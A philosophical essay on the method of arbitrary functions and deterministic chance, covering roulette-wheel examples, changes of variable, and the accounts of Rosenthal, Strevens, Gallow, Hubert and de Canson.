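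Multiplying a density over u by the local stretching factor gives the corresponding density over θ. A flat density over u is therefore twice as high on red as on black when you plot it against θ, and a flat density over θ is twice as high on black as on red when you plot it against u. An observer using V and an observer using V* could each call the other's density jagged, and the mathematics of densities does not determine who is right.

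Most other changes of variable barely affect the probability of red. Suppose one observer spreads probability evenly over speeds from 500 to 1,500 degrees per second, and another spreads it evenly over V², which is proportional to the wheel's energy, across the same range of speeds. The first gives a probability of 46 percent that the wheel will go more than fifteen laps, and the second gives 58.5 percent. But both give red a probability within 0.1 percentage points of one half. Near 1,000 degrees per second, the slope of V² changes by only about 0.2 percent over two strips, whereas the slope of u doubles between a black strip and the next red one. Observers can use different variables and still agree about the colour, as long as the scale of one variable relative to the other hardly changes over a strip or two.

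Rosenthal makes the more general point that only a few very special distortions cause trouble. It's unclear how much this helps. An argument against V* would probably also be an argument for standard quantities, and would then prove far more than the method requires.

### What a change of variable cannot alter

Absolute continuity, which requires only that every set of zero length have zero probability, does not depend on whether we use θ or u. A set of angles has zero length if you can cover it with intervals whose total length is as small as you like. Switching from θ to u lengthens an interval by a factor of at most 4/3, and switching back by at most 3/2, so the same sets have zero length in both variables. Smoothness at a finite grain does depend on the variable, because it depends on how much probability neighbouring intervals of equal length contain, and neighbouring intervals that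 are equally long in θ may not be equally long in u.

This explains how the limit theorems can hold for every absolutely continuous density although V* gives the wrong answer on this wheel. If we keep the density uniform in u but repaint the wheel with 1-degree pockets, each old pocket contains five red and five black ones, so the probability of red is exactly one half. To get two thirds again, we would have to define a new variable. For any given wheel, we can find a change of variable that makes the finite result fail, but no single change makes the limit theorems fail.

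Results about probabilities of exactly zero depend less on the choice of density. In a study of three bodies moving under gravity, Poincaré found that non-recurrent trajectories have zero probability. Mazliak reports that Poincaré said this result did not depend on the convention used to define the probability.

*Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert 2020) relies on the same kind of invariance. Hubert calls a physical behaviour typical if almost all initial conditions lead to it, and holds that the same behaviours are typical under every measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to ordinary volume in phase space (the space of all positions and momenta). This is true if "almost all" means all except a set of zero volume, but it fails if the exceptions can have a small positive volume, which Hubert also allows. For example, only about one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the initial conditions for 1,000 spins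 leads to 1,000 reds, but that part has positive volume, so some absolutely continuous distribution makes the run certain.

### Reasons for preferring ordinary speed

Gallow replies to the problem of V* that the outcome function has to come from a correct dynamical law, and that only certain natural variables belong in such laws. The example supports this, because the law for V, that friction reduces the speed at a constant rate, doesn't involve colour. The law for V* has to include the positions of the red and black pockets, so repainting the wheel would change the law without changing the wheel's motion. Gallow leaves it to others to explain what makes a variable natural, since every account of dynamical laws needs that explanation anyway. One proposal, which Rosenthal takes from the philosopher Jill North, is that the standard quantities give physics its simplest overall formulation.

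This reply assumes that some variables are more natural than others, either in the world itself or according to our best theory of it. It doesn't require a single favoured measure, since V and V² can both be natural even though a uniform density over one is not uniform over the other. But someone who uses V could still have the density that makes red certain. To exclude that density, Gallow needs the further principle that you shouldn't be much more confident in one possibility than in a very similar one unless you have evidence that distinguishes them. This is weaker than the old principle of indifference, which would make all speeds equally probable.

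*Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) gives an exact condition of this kind, though for the distributions that experimenters produce when they prepare a system. It requires that shifting any open set of initial conditions by less than some small distance changes its probability by less than some small amount κ. Shifting the set of red angles on the wheel by one pocket, or 10 degrees, gives the set of black angles. If the permitted distance is more than one pocket, the probabilities of red and black therefore differ by less than κ, and red is within κ/2 of one half.

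But the shift has to be measured in some variable. Measured in u, a red pocket is twice as long as a black one, so each half of it is as long as a black pocket. If equal shifts of u hardly change the probability, each half of the red set is about as probable as the whole black set, and red has a probability of about two thirds. V and V* are so close together that practically the same speeds count as similar in both, so Gallow's principle can't rely on similarity alone. It has to compare intervals of equal length, and which intervals are equal depends on the variable, so the principle can exclude jagged densities only after we have excluded jagged variables. Rosenthal raises this objection to an account by Wayne Myrvold, who also excludes eccentric densities as unreasonable.

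The same 2013 paper traces its condition to David Malament and Sandy Zabell, who argued in 1980 that nobody can prepare a system accurately enough to produce a distribution that isn't absolutely continuous. Critics replied that the exact state after preparation also depends on the exact state before it, so similar settings of the apparatus may lead to very different states. The paper answers that this misreads the argument, which concerns the distributions that people can create. Even so, the argument supports only absolute continuity. The finite result also requires people's control to be coarser than the strips, and the coin-tossing machine shows that this is sometimes false.

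Strevens uses the speeds that actually occur to choose between V and V*. If real spins have a smooth distribution of speeds in V, they have a jagged one in V*, which supports using V. This test still needs an assumption about which variables are natural. Suppose red comes up 90 percent of the time by a fluke. We could then define a variable that stretches the red strips until the recorded speeds look smooth in it, and the strike ratio for red in that variable would be 0.9. If we could choose any variable, requiring smooth frequencies would just give us back the actual frequency of red.

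Strevens's robustness requirement blocks this, because the speeds must also be smoothly distributed in nearly all of the closest possible situations where people made other spins. "Nearly all" again needs a measure, now over possible situations. Strevens chooses "the standard measure over the usual physical quantities", on the grounds that this is how we ordinarily understand claims about what would be likely. Rosenthal objects that with another measure, the same actual frequencies could look very robust or not robust at all. So the requirement brings back a favoured measure, though Strevens doesn't regard it as a probability distribution.

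Counting sequences does not settle which measure is right, because the resulting distribution depends on how the sequences are read as numbers. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky proposed counting all sequences of n zeros and ones equally, extending this to infinite sequences, and reading each sequence as a binary number x between 0 and 1, which gives a uniform distribution. But the 2013 paper shows that reading each sequence as sin²(πx/2) instead gives the logistic map's invariant distribution, which is not uniform. The paper's alternative is to require the measure to be invariant, so that the choice depends partly on the dynamics. This works well for the logistic map, but it rules nothing out for a stopped wheel, where nothing moves and every distribution over the stopping places is invariant.

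### Where the trial begins

Even if everybody uses standard variables, the answer can depend on which moment counts as the start. Gallow's example is a slot machine that produces a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each pull of the lever turns the current number S into

(aS + b) mod 1,

and the machine pays out if the new number is between 0.222 and 0.223. With a = 9245.8698, a value that Gallow suggests, each pull magnifies small differences more than 9,000 times. About one thousandth of the starting numbers, or seeds, in any interval that isn't extremely small lead to a payout on the 300th pull. A smooth density over the seed therefore gives this payout a probability of about 1/1000.

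The casino chose the seed by selecting six candidates at random and rolling a die to pick one. Only the third candidate leads to a payout on the 300th pull. So the machine pays out on that pull if and only if the die landed on three, and a smooth density over how the die was thrown gives a probability of 1/6. Both outcome functions are correct and microconstant, and both densities are smooth in ordinary variables.

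The two densities can't both describe the same person's information. For someone who knows the six candidates, the smooth density over the throw becomes six spikes over the seed, each with probability 1/6. That distribution isn't even absolutely continuous, so smoothness at one stage of a process doesn't guarantee smoothness at the next.

Suppose a million casinos each seeded a machine in this way. For about 6,000 of the machines, exactly one of the six candidates would lead to a payout on the 300th pull, and about 1,000 of those machines would pay out. Nearly all the other machines would have no winning candidate. The overall payout rate is therefore 1/1000, but the rate among machines that fit Gallow's description is 1/6.

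Gallow accepts that the payout has both chances and uses evidence to decide which should guide a bet. Someone who knows that exactly one candidate wins has information about the seed, which makes the 1/1000 chance a bad guide. That information doesn't favour any particular throw of the die, so 1/6 remains a good guide. Someone who knows only that the casino used six random candidates and a die should use 1/1000. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's older rule also gives 1/6 here, because it uses statistics from the narrowest class that fits the case. Gallow endorses this rule for cases like this one and explains why it works by appealing to evidence.

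We could also choose between the chances by preferring the earlier starting point. Rosenthal's suggestion to start before the push in the trickster case does this, as a defence against eccentric densities in general. According to *A Humean Guide to Spielraum Probabilities*, von Kries similarly required the ranges that define a probability to be "original", and Rosenthal describes the aim as finding a "primordial" space of initial conditions.

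Rosenthal doesn't fully endorse this defence, for two reasons. First, a defender could move the start further back whenever the starting conditions turned out to be eccentric, so no evidence could count against the account. Second, the start might end up somewhere strange. We normally take a throw of a die to begin when the die leaves the hand, and it would be embarrassing to have to begin with the state of the gambler's whole body as the gambler picks up the die.

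The slot machine adds a third difficulty. The casino selected the six candidates before it rolled the die. The probability is 1/1000 if we start from the seed and 1/6 if we start from the throw, but it is 1/1000 again if we start from the selection of candidates and use a smooth density over both the candidates and the throw. An earlier start isn't always a better guide, because it can discard something that the observer knows.

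Strevens, by contrast, considers only the last part of the causal story. Two people may spin a wheel for quite different reasons, but their speeds belong in the same class if the same kind of bodily mechanism makes the distribution of speeds smooth. When different classes of initial conditions give different probabilities for the same event, Strevens treats the choice between those probabilities as a problem about evidence, much as Gallow does. Considering only the last part of the story avoids an endless search for earlier causes, but it requires a theory of explanation to determine where that part begins.

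Hubert starts from the initial conditions of the whole universe, the earliest possible starting point, which removes the arbitrary cut between the croupier and the wheel. Probabilities are the long-run frequencies that repeatable processes have in almost all possible universes, and the eccentric densities that trouble Poincaré's method come from special initial conditions that almost no universe has. Hubert treats a machine that repeats exactly the same toss separately, and gives heads a probability of 100 percent there. But "almost all" allows exceptions with a small positive volume, so we still need a measure on the universe's phase space, and absolute continuity alone is too weak to determine which sets of universes are small.

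## Where the initial distribution comes from

The probability of red depends on an initial density, so a theory of probability built on the method has to explain what that density represents. It can't simply be a distribution of chances. As Gallow points out, an incompatibilist could accept the whole method and insist that the only suitable density is the one that gives the chances of the starting speeds. In a deterministic world, the speed that actually occurs would have chance 1, and the chance of red would again be 0 or 1. Compatibilists have therefore tried to define the density in terms of something other than chance, or to do without a density.

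### Proportions of possible states

Rosenthal tries to do without an initial distribution. In Rosenthal's view, the constant proportion of starting speeds that produce red on a half-red wheel itself makes the probability of red one half, and there is no need to suppose that starting speeds follow any distribution.

The older rule of counting equally possible cases also used proportions, but it treated cases as equally possible when nobody knew a reason to favour one. In Rosenthal's account, the probabilities come from physical facts, such as how a die's mass is distributed, and ignorance only explains why nobody can predict a single throw. A loaded die also has probabilities, because its six outcomes take up unequal but constant proportions.

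The weak point is the step from possible speeds to actual ones. Half of all possible speeds lead to red, but people may not use those speeds half the time. The problem is clearer with two spins, which Rosenthal treats as one larger experiment whose initial condition is a pair of speeds. A quarter of the pairs in any region that isn't too small lead to red twice. But if a machine copies the croupier's first push exactly for the second spin, red will come up twice about half the time, although the wheel and the proportions haven't changed. Rosenthal recognizes that the proportions give the right probabilities for a series only if the spins are independent, and the layout of the strips doesn't determine whether they are.

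Rosenthal's suggestion of starting the experiment earlier would deal with the copying machine. Rosenthal also thinks that the proportions should guide anyone whose knowledge and control are limited, because they can do no better. This is a restricted form of David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that if you know the chance of an event, your confidence in it should equal that chance. Lewis applied the principle even to people who know everything about the past, but in a deterministic world such knowledge would reveal the colour, so Rosenthal's version covers only people with coarse information.

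This answer seems to rely on more than proportions. Someone who knows the speed only to within 50 degrees per second should be half confident of red if their confidence is spread smoothly over the range, but then the conclusion depends partly on smooth degrees of belief. Strevens makes a related complaint that any clear justification for defining probability as a proportion must assume that some distribution over initial conditions exists.

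Rosenthal's best defence is that rival accounts also rely on proportions. Many writers use the strips to explain why red comes up half the time, but don't define probability by them. If the proportion of speeds that produce red depended on an arbitrary choice of how to measure speed, their explanation would be as arbitrary as Rosenthal's definition.

### Lucky urns and presidents called James

Strevens adds facts about the speeds that actually occur. This brings the account closer to frequentism, the view that the probability of red is simply how often red comes up. Strevens uses three imaginary universes to show what is wrong with frequentism.

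In the first universe, people draw a ball 10,000 times from an urn that is half red and half white, and about 50 percent of the draws are red. The second universe is the same, except that by a fluke 90 percent of the draws are red. The third contains the United States of Chimerica, which has 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. A simple frequentist has to say that the probability of red is 50 percent in the first universe and 90 percent in the second, and that a president of Chimerica has a 10 percent probability of being called James. But only the first number reflects how the process works. If physicists discovered that the statistics of gases were like those of the presidents' names, their theories might still make good predictions, but Strevens thinks the discovery would revolutionize our picture of the world.

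Strevens tells the cases apart by asking what would have happened if there had been more draws or elections. If people had drawn another 500 balls in either of the first two universes, about half would probably have been red. But further elections in Chimerica would not have been particularly likely to produce 10 percent Jameses.

A frequentist could use the word "probably" to pass the test unfairly. Suppose that exactly half of the 500 extra balls in the second universe are red. The overall share of red is then still 88 percent, so a frequentist can say that red would have had a probability of about 88 percent, which makes a similar share of red in the new draws "probable". Strevens blocks this by stating the claim without probability. The claim is that about half of the new balls are red in nearly all of the possible worlds that are most like ours except that somebody makes the extra draws.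 Strevens suggests 95 percent as a reasonable reading of "nearly all".

Coin tosses pass this test. For 500 tosses that nobody made, we imagine a world exactly like ours until just before they would have begun, when somebody appears and offers you $100 to toss a coin 500 times. After that, events follow the laws of nature. The spin rates depend on the state of you and your surroundings, the timing of the tosses, and the coin. Strevens argues that nearly any ordinary state, with nearly any timing and any normal coin, would produce a smooth distribution of spin rates. Nobody can prove this from physiology, but people already produce smooth distributions with a wide range of coins, and they would surely have done so with a dollar coin that showed Susan Sontag instead of Susan B. Anthony. The average spin may change with the person or the day, but as long as the distribution stays smooth, the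 dynamics produce a stable frequency of one half.

Strevens needs a measure over possible worlds to say what "nearly all" means, but argues that this measure isn't a hidden physical probability. In a deterministic world, the small change that starts the imaginary tosses would break a law of nature, so it has no physical probability, yet we're confident about how the tosses would have turned out. This is a good argument that his account doesn't presuppose physical probabilities, but it doesn't answer Rosenthal's objection that a different measure could change what counts as "nearly all".

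Strevens lets the reader decide whether the actual speeds must be smoothly distributed, or whether it's enough that they would have been in nearly all similar worlds. Without the first requirement, heads can have a probability of one half in a world with only 20 coin tosses, or in one where a long fluke made the distribution of actual speeds jagged, but the probability may then be useless for predicting what happens there. With the requirement, a probability always has some connection with actual results, but it doesn't exist if there is a big enough fluke. Strevens says no account can both guarantee that connection and let probabilities survive such flukes.

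A croupier sets the starting speed of a roulette wheel, but many natural systems produce their own initial conditions. The positions of animals at the end of one month are their starting positions for the next, as if the outcome of each spin set the speed of the next one. In such a system, the process that produces the outcomes can also keep the distribution of initial conditions smooth. The account then needs no separate facts like those about a croupier's body, except to explain the starting positions in the first month.

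Abrams relies more heavily on frequencies, because he fits the sizes of small ranges of speed to croupiers' records. On this account, a fluke that affected every croupier would change the probability of red, as in the second urn universe. Rosenthal objects that the sizes then depend on unexplained frequencies, when the ranges were meant to explain frequencies.

### Diffuse opinions and reasonable ones

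The statistician Leonard Savage took the density to be somebody's opinion. In an unfinished 1971 article, discussed by Gallow, he treated chance as widespread agreement. People who disagree about the speed of the wheel can have nearly identical opinions about the colour if their opinions about the speed are "sufficiently diffuse". This account involves nothing mysterious, because people certainly have opinions.

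Gallow finds three faults in it. Some people's opinions aren't diffuse, and Savage himself concedes that the result doesn't apply to someone who feels sure of the second decimal of the speed. Some people don't know how the system works, so their opinions about the outcome don't match their opinions about the initial conditions. Most people have no opinion about the starting speed and may not realize that it matters.

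Wayne Myrvold (2012) replaces actual opinions with reasonable ones. The relevant densities are those you could reasonably hold if you knew the dynamics and had formed an opinion about the speed, even if nobody has actually formed one. Myrvold rules out jagged densities as unreasonable because he assumes that people generally can't get good evidence about the exact speed. Gallow objects that good evidence about the result can make a jagged density reasonable without changing the chance of that result.

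Gallow's own account therefore takes away all the evidence. An ur-prior is the set of degrees of belief that it would be reasonable to have before learning anything whatever. Write φ for the outcome function, φ⁻¹(o) for the set of initial conditions that lead to outcome o, and f for a reasonable ur-prior. If φ is correct and microconstant, the chance of o is

Ch_φ(o) = f( φ⁻¹(o) | φ is correct ).

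For the wheel, the chance of red is how confident someone should be that the starting speed lies in a red strip if they know nothing except how the speed determines the colour. Gallow allows that it may be indeterminate whether this number is 0.50001 or 0.49999, as long as it is definitely not 0.6.

### Deriving the Principal Principle

Lewis held that nobody should call a feature of the world "chance" without showing how knowledge of it could constrain reasonable belief. Gallow meets this demand by deriving a version of the Principal Principle:

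1. On Gallow's account, "the chance of red is x" combines two claims: that φ is correct, and that a reasonable ur-prior, given φ, has confidence x in the red-producing speeds.
2. If φ is correct, the wheel stops on red exactly when its speed is one of those. The ordinary rules of probability therefore require the same confidence x in red itself.
3. Someone who supposes that φ is correct, and that the reasonable initial confidence in red given φ is x, should have confidence x in red. Gallow calls this an enkratic principle.
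4. It follows that f(red | the chance of red is x) = x.
5. Further evidence E is admissible if adding it leaves that number unchanged. So for any admissible E, f(red | the chance of red is x, and E) = x.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A critic could say that a false claim about what is reasonable doesn't become a good guide just because you suppose it. If the reasonable confidence is really one half, perhaps you should stay at one half even when you suppose it is 0.3. Gallow has some sympathy for this view when people are unsure what their evidence is, but not when they have no evidence at all, and offers no further argument to those who disagree. The fifth step is true by the definition of "admissible", so we still have to work out which evidence is admissible. For example, a report that the speed was between 4.15 and 4.16 metres per second is not admissible.

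We often know a chance without knowing the outcome function behind it. Gallow extends the principle to such cases, provided that only finitely many outcome functions could give the chance x and that learning that several of them do so would still leave your confidence at x. This lets people learn about chances from frequencies. Suppose a wheel is hidden behind a curtain, and you are 60 percent confident that it is half red and 40 percent confident that it is one-third red. Your confidence in red on the first spin should be about 43 percent. If 10 of the first 30 spins are red, and the spins are independent, your confidence that the wheel is one-third red should rise from 40 to about 78 percent, even if you know nothing about friction or starting speeds.

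Barry Loewer objects that nobody's ignorance about a gas can explain what the gas does. Gallow agrees, and says that the dynamics alone explain it. The facts about reasonable belief show only that the result was to be expected, much as a fact of logic can show that an explanation entails its conclusion without being part of what caused the result. In Gallow's example, people toss a €1 coin and a £1 coin 1,000 times each. The €1 coin lands heads about 500 times and the £1 coin never does. The chance of getting within 30 of 500 heads is about 95 percent, so we can explain the €1 coin's result by saying that it was likely.

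But the two coins have the same dynamics, which allow either result. They differ in how people launched them, so a full explanation of the first coin's result would have to mention that its launches were unlike the second coin's. Gallow replies that anyone who wants an explanation to rule out every other result shouldn't expect chances to explain frequencies at all. That is fair, but Strevens's account includes some of the missing facts, because it requires the actual launches to be smooth.

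Strevens also objects that treating physical probabilities as projected opinions leaves open which physical facts make the projection useful. The coin-tossing machine shows why we need an answer. Gallow accepts that heads still has a chance of one half when the machine tosses the coin, although nobody who knows how the machine works and which side started up should be guided by that chance. If machines tossed all the coins, it would be a poor guide to the frequency of heads. To explain why it is such a good guide in our world, we need to know that human hands are imprecise, which is a physical fact rather than a fact about reasonable belief.

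### Quantum noise

Quantum mechanics might supply a spread of initial conditions without relying on proportions, records or opinions. If a croupier's nerves and muscles amplify quantum events, two croupiers in exactly the same state could spin the wheel at different speeds, and each speed would have a physical probability. The spread wouldn't have to be wide, since random disturbances of a thousandth of the average speed are enough to cancel the effect of a density of speeds that would otherwise make red certain.

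Lewis wondered whether quantum chance affects a coin toss enough to give heads a chance of one half. Gallow thinks the tossing machine decisively shows that it does not. Random variation of half a turn would bring the chance of heads close to one half, yet the machine can produce heads every time, so quantum effects in the mechanism and during the flight must be far too small to matter. But a machine has no nervous system, so we can't infer from its results how much quantum events contribute to the variation between launches by hand.

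Even a large contribution from fundamental randomness would not explain probability in deterministic systems. Strevens says that if a croupier's behaviour were fundamentally random, we would have our initial distribution but would have learned nothing useful about deterministic probability. A coin in a purely Newtonian world, which has no such randomness, could presumably still land heads half the time.

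In quantum mechanics itself, probabilities come from the Born rule. A particle can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of two states, and the rule says that the probability of finding it in either one is the squared size of that state's weight. In *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, Liam Bonds and colleagues try to obtain the rule from the method. Their model is a particle with the potential energy

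V(x) = ¼ λ(x² − a²)²,

which has one well at +a and another at −a. The wells represent the two possible readings of a measuring device. The particle starts in the state αΨ₊ + βΨ₋, where Ψ₊ is concentrated in the right-hand well and Ψ₋ in the left-hand one, so the Born rule gives probabilities of |α|² and |β|².

Landsman and Reuvers had already shown that a tiny bump in the potential, which they call a flea, can concentrate the particle's lowest-energy state almost entirely in one well. They explained even odds by saying that we have no reason to expect the flea on one side rather than the other. Van Heugten and Wolters replied that this can't explain uneven odds, because the odds would depend on the flea and not on α and β.

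Bonds and colleagues give the flea an initial density and follow the particle over time. Each flea produces a slightly different gap between the energies of the two lowest states, and the gap determines how fast the phase between those states turns. After a long time the phases for different fleas are spread evenly around a circle, just as minor planets with different speeds spread around the zodiac. Averaging over the fleas then cancels the interference between the states. Bonds and colleagues then let Planck's constant go to zero, so that each state settles into one well. The result is a mixture with weights |α|² and |β|², whatever the initial density over fleas was.

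For the full model, Bonds and colleagues assume that the distribution over fleas has a density in terms of the energy levels, that the energy levels identify the flea, and that the two lowest states approach the two wells quickly enough as Planck's constant shrinks. Numerical work supports the claim that the states approach the wells, but the required speed is a strong further assumption. Bonds and colleagues acknowledge that they derived some probabilities from others.

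The derivation also seems to use the Born rule. In the simpler two-state version of the model, let δ be the strength of the flea and Δ the energy gap without it. If the particle starts entirely in one well, the squared weight of the other well never rises above

Δ² / (δ² + Δ²).

This is less than 1 percent if δ is ten times Δ, and Δ shrinks exponentially as Planck's constant goes to zero. So in that limit a particle that starts with weights α and β keeps practically the same squared weights under every flea. No single flea in this calculation moves a superposition into one well, although Bonds and colleagues describe some fleas as leading to one well and the rest to the other. Averaging removes the interference and leaves the squared weights unchanged. Reading the squared weights as the probabilities of two outcomes requires the Born rule, which the averages in the proof already use. The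 method therefore helps explain why the interference disappears, but not why the squared weights are probabilities.

### Tiny changes to the actual world

Another idea is to take all the possible states within some distance E of the exact state of the universe and find the share of them that lead to the event by a certain time. If E is extremely small, the share is 0 or 1, because every state in the group leads to what actually happens. If E is enormous, most of the states contain no roulette wheel. In between, the share may hardly change over a wide range of distances, and its value there could be the probability.

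This works well for red. Suppose the wheel starts at 1,000.5 degrees per second and stops on black. If we allow only changes of less than half a degree per second, none of the altered speeds gives red. If we raise the limit to anywhere from 10 to several hundred degrees per second, the share of red is within about 2.5 percentage points of one half. Unlike Rosenthal's proportions, this share is defined for a single spin.

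It works less well for the bet that the wheel will turn more than fifteen laps, which requires a speed of about 1,039 degrees per second. The share is zero until we allow changes of 39 degrees per second, then climbs to 31 percent at 100 and 46 percent at 500 without levelling off in between. The only obvious probability is therefore zero. But the probability depends on when we make the change. If we altered the world an hour before the spin instead, chaos might change the croupier's push, and the answer could be quite different.

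The share can also level off at two different values. In the earlier system of two rooms, the state changes rooms only very rarely. If the state is in the left room, and the changes are large enough to alter the chaotic number but not the room, nearly all of the altered states are still in the left room after 1,000 steps. If the changes are large enough to switch the room as well, the share is one half. Each value is stable over its own range of distances, so we would need a further reason to prefer one.

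All these shares are based on a uniform distribution over the nearby states. For a finite number of particles, we can use ordinary volume in the space of positions and velocities. If describing the universe takes infinitely many numbers, as it does with a continuous field, ordinary volume has no counterpart, and we would have to choose another distribution. Even for the wheel, "uniform" depends on the variable. If we spread the changes evenly over the distorted speed V*, the share of red settles near two thirds. This approach applies Rosenthal's account to a neighbourhood of the actual state, and it has the same problem with measures.

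### Whether the explanation is circular

The inputs to all of these accounts obey the laws of probability, since lengths, recorded frequencies and reasonable degrees of belief add up in the same way as chances. But an explanation of chance is circular only if its input is itself chance, and none of these is. Strevens says explicitly that even if the starting speeds have a physical probability distribution, it plays no part in the definition of the probability of red. Quantum noise is itself a matter of chance, so it could explain the chances of coin tosses but not chance in general.

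Hubert, who defines probabilities as the frequencies that endless series would have in almost all possible universes, tries to get by with a very weak input. Let λ be a measure on the possible initial states of the universe. For N tosses of a fair coin, the law of large numbers gives

λ( |share of heads − 1/2| < ε ) ≈ 1

if N is large enough for the chosen ε. Hubert insists that λ is not a probability, and that its only purpose is to distinguish large sets of universes from small ones. For example, if the tosses are uncorrelated and N is 10,000, at least 93 percent of universes, as measured by λ, have a share of heads within 2 percentage points of one half. In one real series of 10,000 tosses, published in 1946, Kerrich got 5,067 heads.

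Older frequency theories also used infinite series of hypothetical tosses. Alan Hájek objected that if a coin is tossed only once, no fact determines how it would have landed on a second toss. Hubert replies that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe determine this.

A critic could still say that Hubert's definition assumes probabilities, but it depends less on λ's values between 0 and 1 than the proof of the formula suggests. The proof needs λ to give heads a value of one half on each toss and to make different tosses uncorrelated. The set of universes in which the first toss lands heads is neither large nor small, so the proof seems to use λ for more than distinguishing large sets from small ones. But suppose we replace λ with a measure that counts only the universes in which the first toss lands heads. The new measure gives heads a value of 1 on that toss, yet the share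 of heads in an endless series still approaches one half. The same is true of every measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to λ, so Hubert's definition is itself an application of the method of arbitrary functions.

However, real series are finite, and an absolutely continuous measure can still favour any proportion of heads in them. To rule out such measures, Hubert needs a reason to trust λ that doesn't come from the laws of motion.

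## Whether agreement among observers amounts to objectivity

De Canson (2022) argues in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* that many philosophers are wrong to think that agreement among observers with different smooth densities helps to make the probability of red objective. She allows that the probability may well be objective, but denies that the dynamics make it so.

The word "objective" has three meanings in this debate. It can mean that a probability is about the world, in that it represents something other than somebody's state of mind. It can mean that a degree of belief is correct, so that anyone who disagrees with it is wrong. Or it can mean that a probability is robust, in that its values for coarse outcomes such as colours barely depend on its values for details such as exact speeds.

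### About the world, or correct

Her argument about the world runs as follows:

1. The method is a mathematical theorem. The only probabilities in it are those of sets of starting speeds, and it holds whatever they represent.
2. Anyone who applies the theorem must therefore decide separately whether they represent frequencies, opinions or something else.
3. To get a probability for the colour itself, we have to add a rule that gives red the same probability as the speeds that lead to red. If the new probability represents the same sort of thing as the old one, we have just copied our earlier decision. If it represents something else, we have another decision to make.
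4. So the method can't show that the probability of red is about the world, and it has no bearing on whether chance is compatible with determinism.

The first three steps look right. Frequencies of speeds give frequencies of colours, and opinions about speeds give opinions about colours. The end of the fourth step goes too far. Rosenthal identifies the probability with the proportion of speeds that lead to red, which is a fact about the wheel and doesn't depend on an initial density. The theorem provides a reason to call that proportion a probability, because nearly every smooth density leads to the same number, but it doesn't require it.

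De Canson imagines Beth and Carl, who have the same evidence about a half-red wheel. Beth's confidence in red is 1/3 and Carl's is 1/2. Myrvold holds that the dynamics can make one of these values more correct than the other. De Canson replies that his account gets its authority from an added principle that people should match their beliefs to the probability he has defined.

She then gives an argument she considers better, using an urn with six numbered balls. The odd balls are white and the even ones blue, but the person drawing doesn't know this. They give each odd ball a probability of 0.1, so they give drawing ball 1, 3 or 5 a probability of 0.3. A trusted source has told them that white and blue are equally likely, so they give drawing white a probability of 0.5. But drawing white and drawing ball 1, 3 or 5 are the same event, so the two probabilities can't both be correct. She calls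 this a Frege case, after the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who studied how people can hold conflicting beliefs about one thing under two descriptions.

Someone at the wheel can make the same mistake. Their density may give a probability of 1/2 to the speeds that produce black, while a rumour about brakes under the red pockets leads them to give black a probability of 1/3. This is incorrect because of a general rule against having two degrees of belief in one state of affairs. The rule applies equally to the urn, where nothing moves, so she concludes that the dynamics don't make a belief about colour correct or incorrect.

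However, this rule only relates an observer's opinion about colour to the same observer's opinion about speed, so it can't make two observers agree about speed. Two observers who expect different average pushes can both obey the rule on every bet and still nearly agree about red while disagreeing widely about whether the wheel will go more than fifteen laps. The rule is the same for both bets, so the difference comes from how each bet divides up the range of speeds, and the wheel's motion determines that.

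De Canson is still right about Beth. If Beth has a smooth density and uses the true outcome function, her 1/3 conflicts with her own opinions. If her density sits mostly on black strips, her 1/3 is consistent, and calling it wrong requires a further norm of the kind Gallow and Myrvold defend. De Canson also sets a strict standard, under which two people who assign 1/2 and 26/50 to the same outcome can't both be correct. The theorem gives only approximate agreement on any real wheel, so it could never meet that standard.

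### Urns, needles and digits

Butterfield calls the method's probabilities "robust in a vivid sense", because they stay the same whichever density you choose from a wide class. Butterfield counts behaviour as emergent if it is novel or surprising, and robust, relative to some comparison class. It is surprising that we can deduce even odds on red and black from an arbitrary density, though Butterfield concedes that the odds themselves are hardly surprising. Butterfield also sees a hint here that a deterministic world can have "objectively correct" probabilities, but chooses not to develop it.

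De Canson accepts the robustness but denies that it is a kind of objectivity. She points out that many features of a chaotic system are objective even though they depend very sensitively on its initial state, so something can be objective without being robust. But Butterfield's hint depends only on the converse, that robustness is some reason to call a probability objective, and de Canson's examples don't count against that. A better reason for doubt is that robustness is always relative to a class of densities. If we choose the densities that are smooth in the distorted speed V*, which stretches the red strips, the probability of red is two thirds and just as robust.

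She also considers a more promising kind of invariance. A probability would have a good claim to be objective if it stayed the same whichever class we put the case in. The probability that a man gets lung cancer depends on whether we class him with all patients, with smokers or with heavy smokers. The probability of red also changes with the class. In the class that contains only this one spin, the actual speed has probability 1, and so does the actual colour.

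Finally, she claims that even the robustness does not depend on the dynamics. The theorem requires a map from detailed states to coarse outcomes, but that map can describe either a motion or how a set of balls is painted.

The urn doesn't support this as it stands, because the probability of white isn't robust. Different people can give it any value from 0 to 1, and the person in the example gives it 0.3. To make the urn behave like the wheel, we need many balls and beliefs that vary smoothly with the number on the ball. Suppose an observer thinks a ball's probability of being drawn is proportional to its number. If the balls are alternately white and blue, the probability of white is 43 percent with six balls and 49.9 percent with 600. But if balls 1 to 300 are white and the other 300 are blue, it is only 25 percent. So a static map can produce robustness, but only if it interleaves the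 outcomes finely.

Buffon's needle, which Butterfield discusses, is a more natural static example. You throw a needle of length l onto a table ruled with parallel lines a distance d apart, where d is greater than l. The textbook probability that the needle crosses a line is 2l/πd, or about 32 percent if the needle is half as long as the gap. This calculation assumes that the needle's centre is equally likely to land anywhere between two lines. Borel indicated, and Hostinský proved, that you don't need this assumption if the table has enough lines and you shorten the needle in step with the gaps. Even if you think needles tend to land near the middle of the table, the answer hardly changes, and the reason is the pattern on the table rather than any motion.

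The ruled lines make observers' opinions about the needle's position irrelevant, but not their opinions about its angle. At an angle φ to the lines, the needle crosses one with probability (l/d) sin φ, so an observer who expects it to land nearly parallel to them should give a probability much lower than 32 percent. Ruling more lines won't change this, but spinning the needle fast as you throw it makes opinions about angle irrelevant too, because the final angle then behaves like the stopping place of a roulette wheel.

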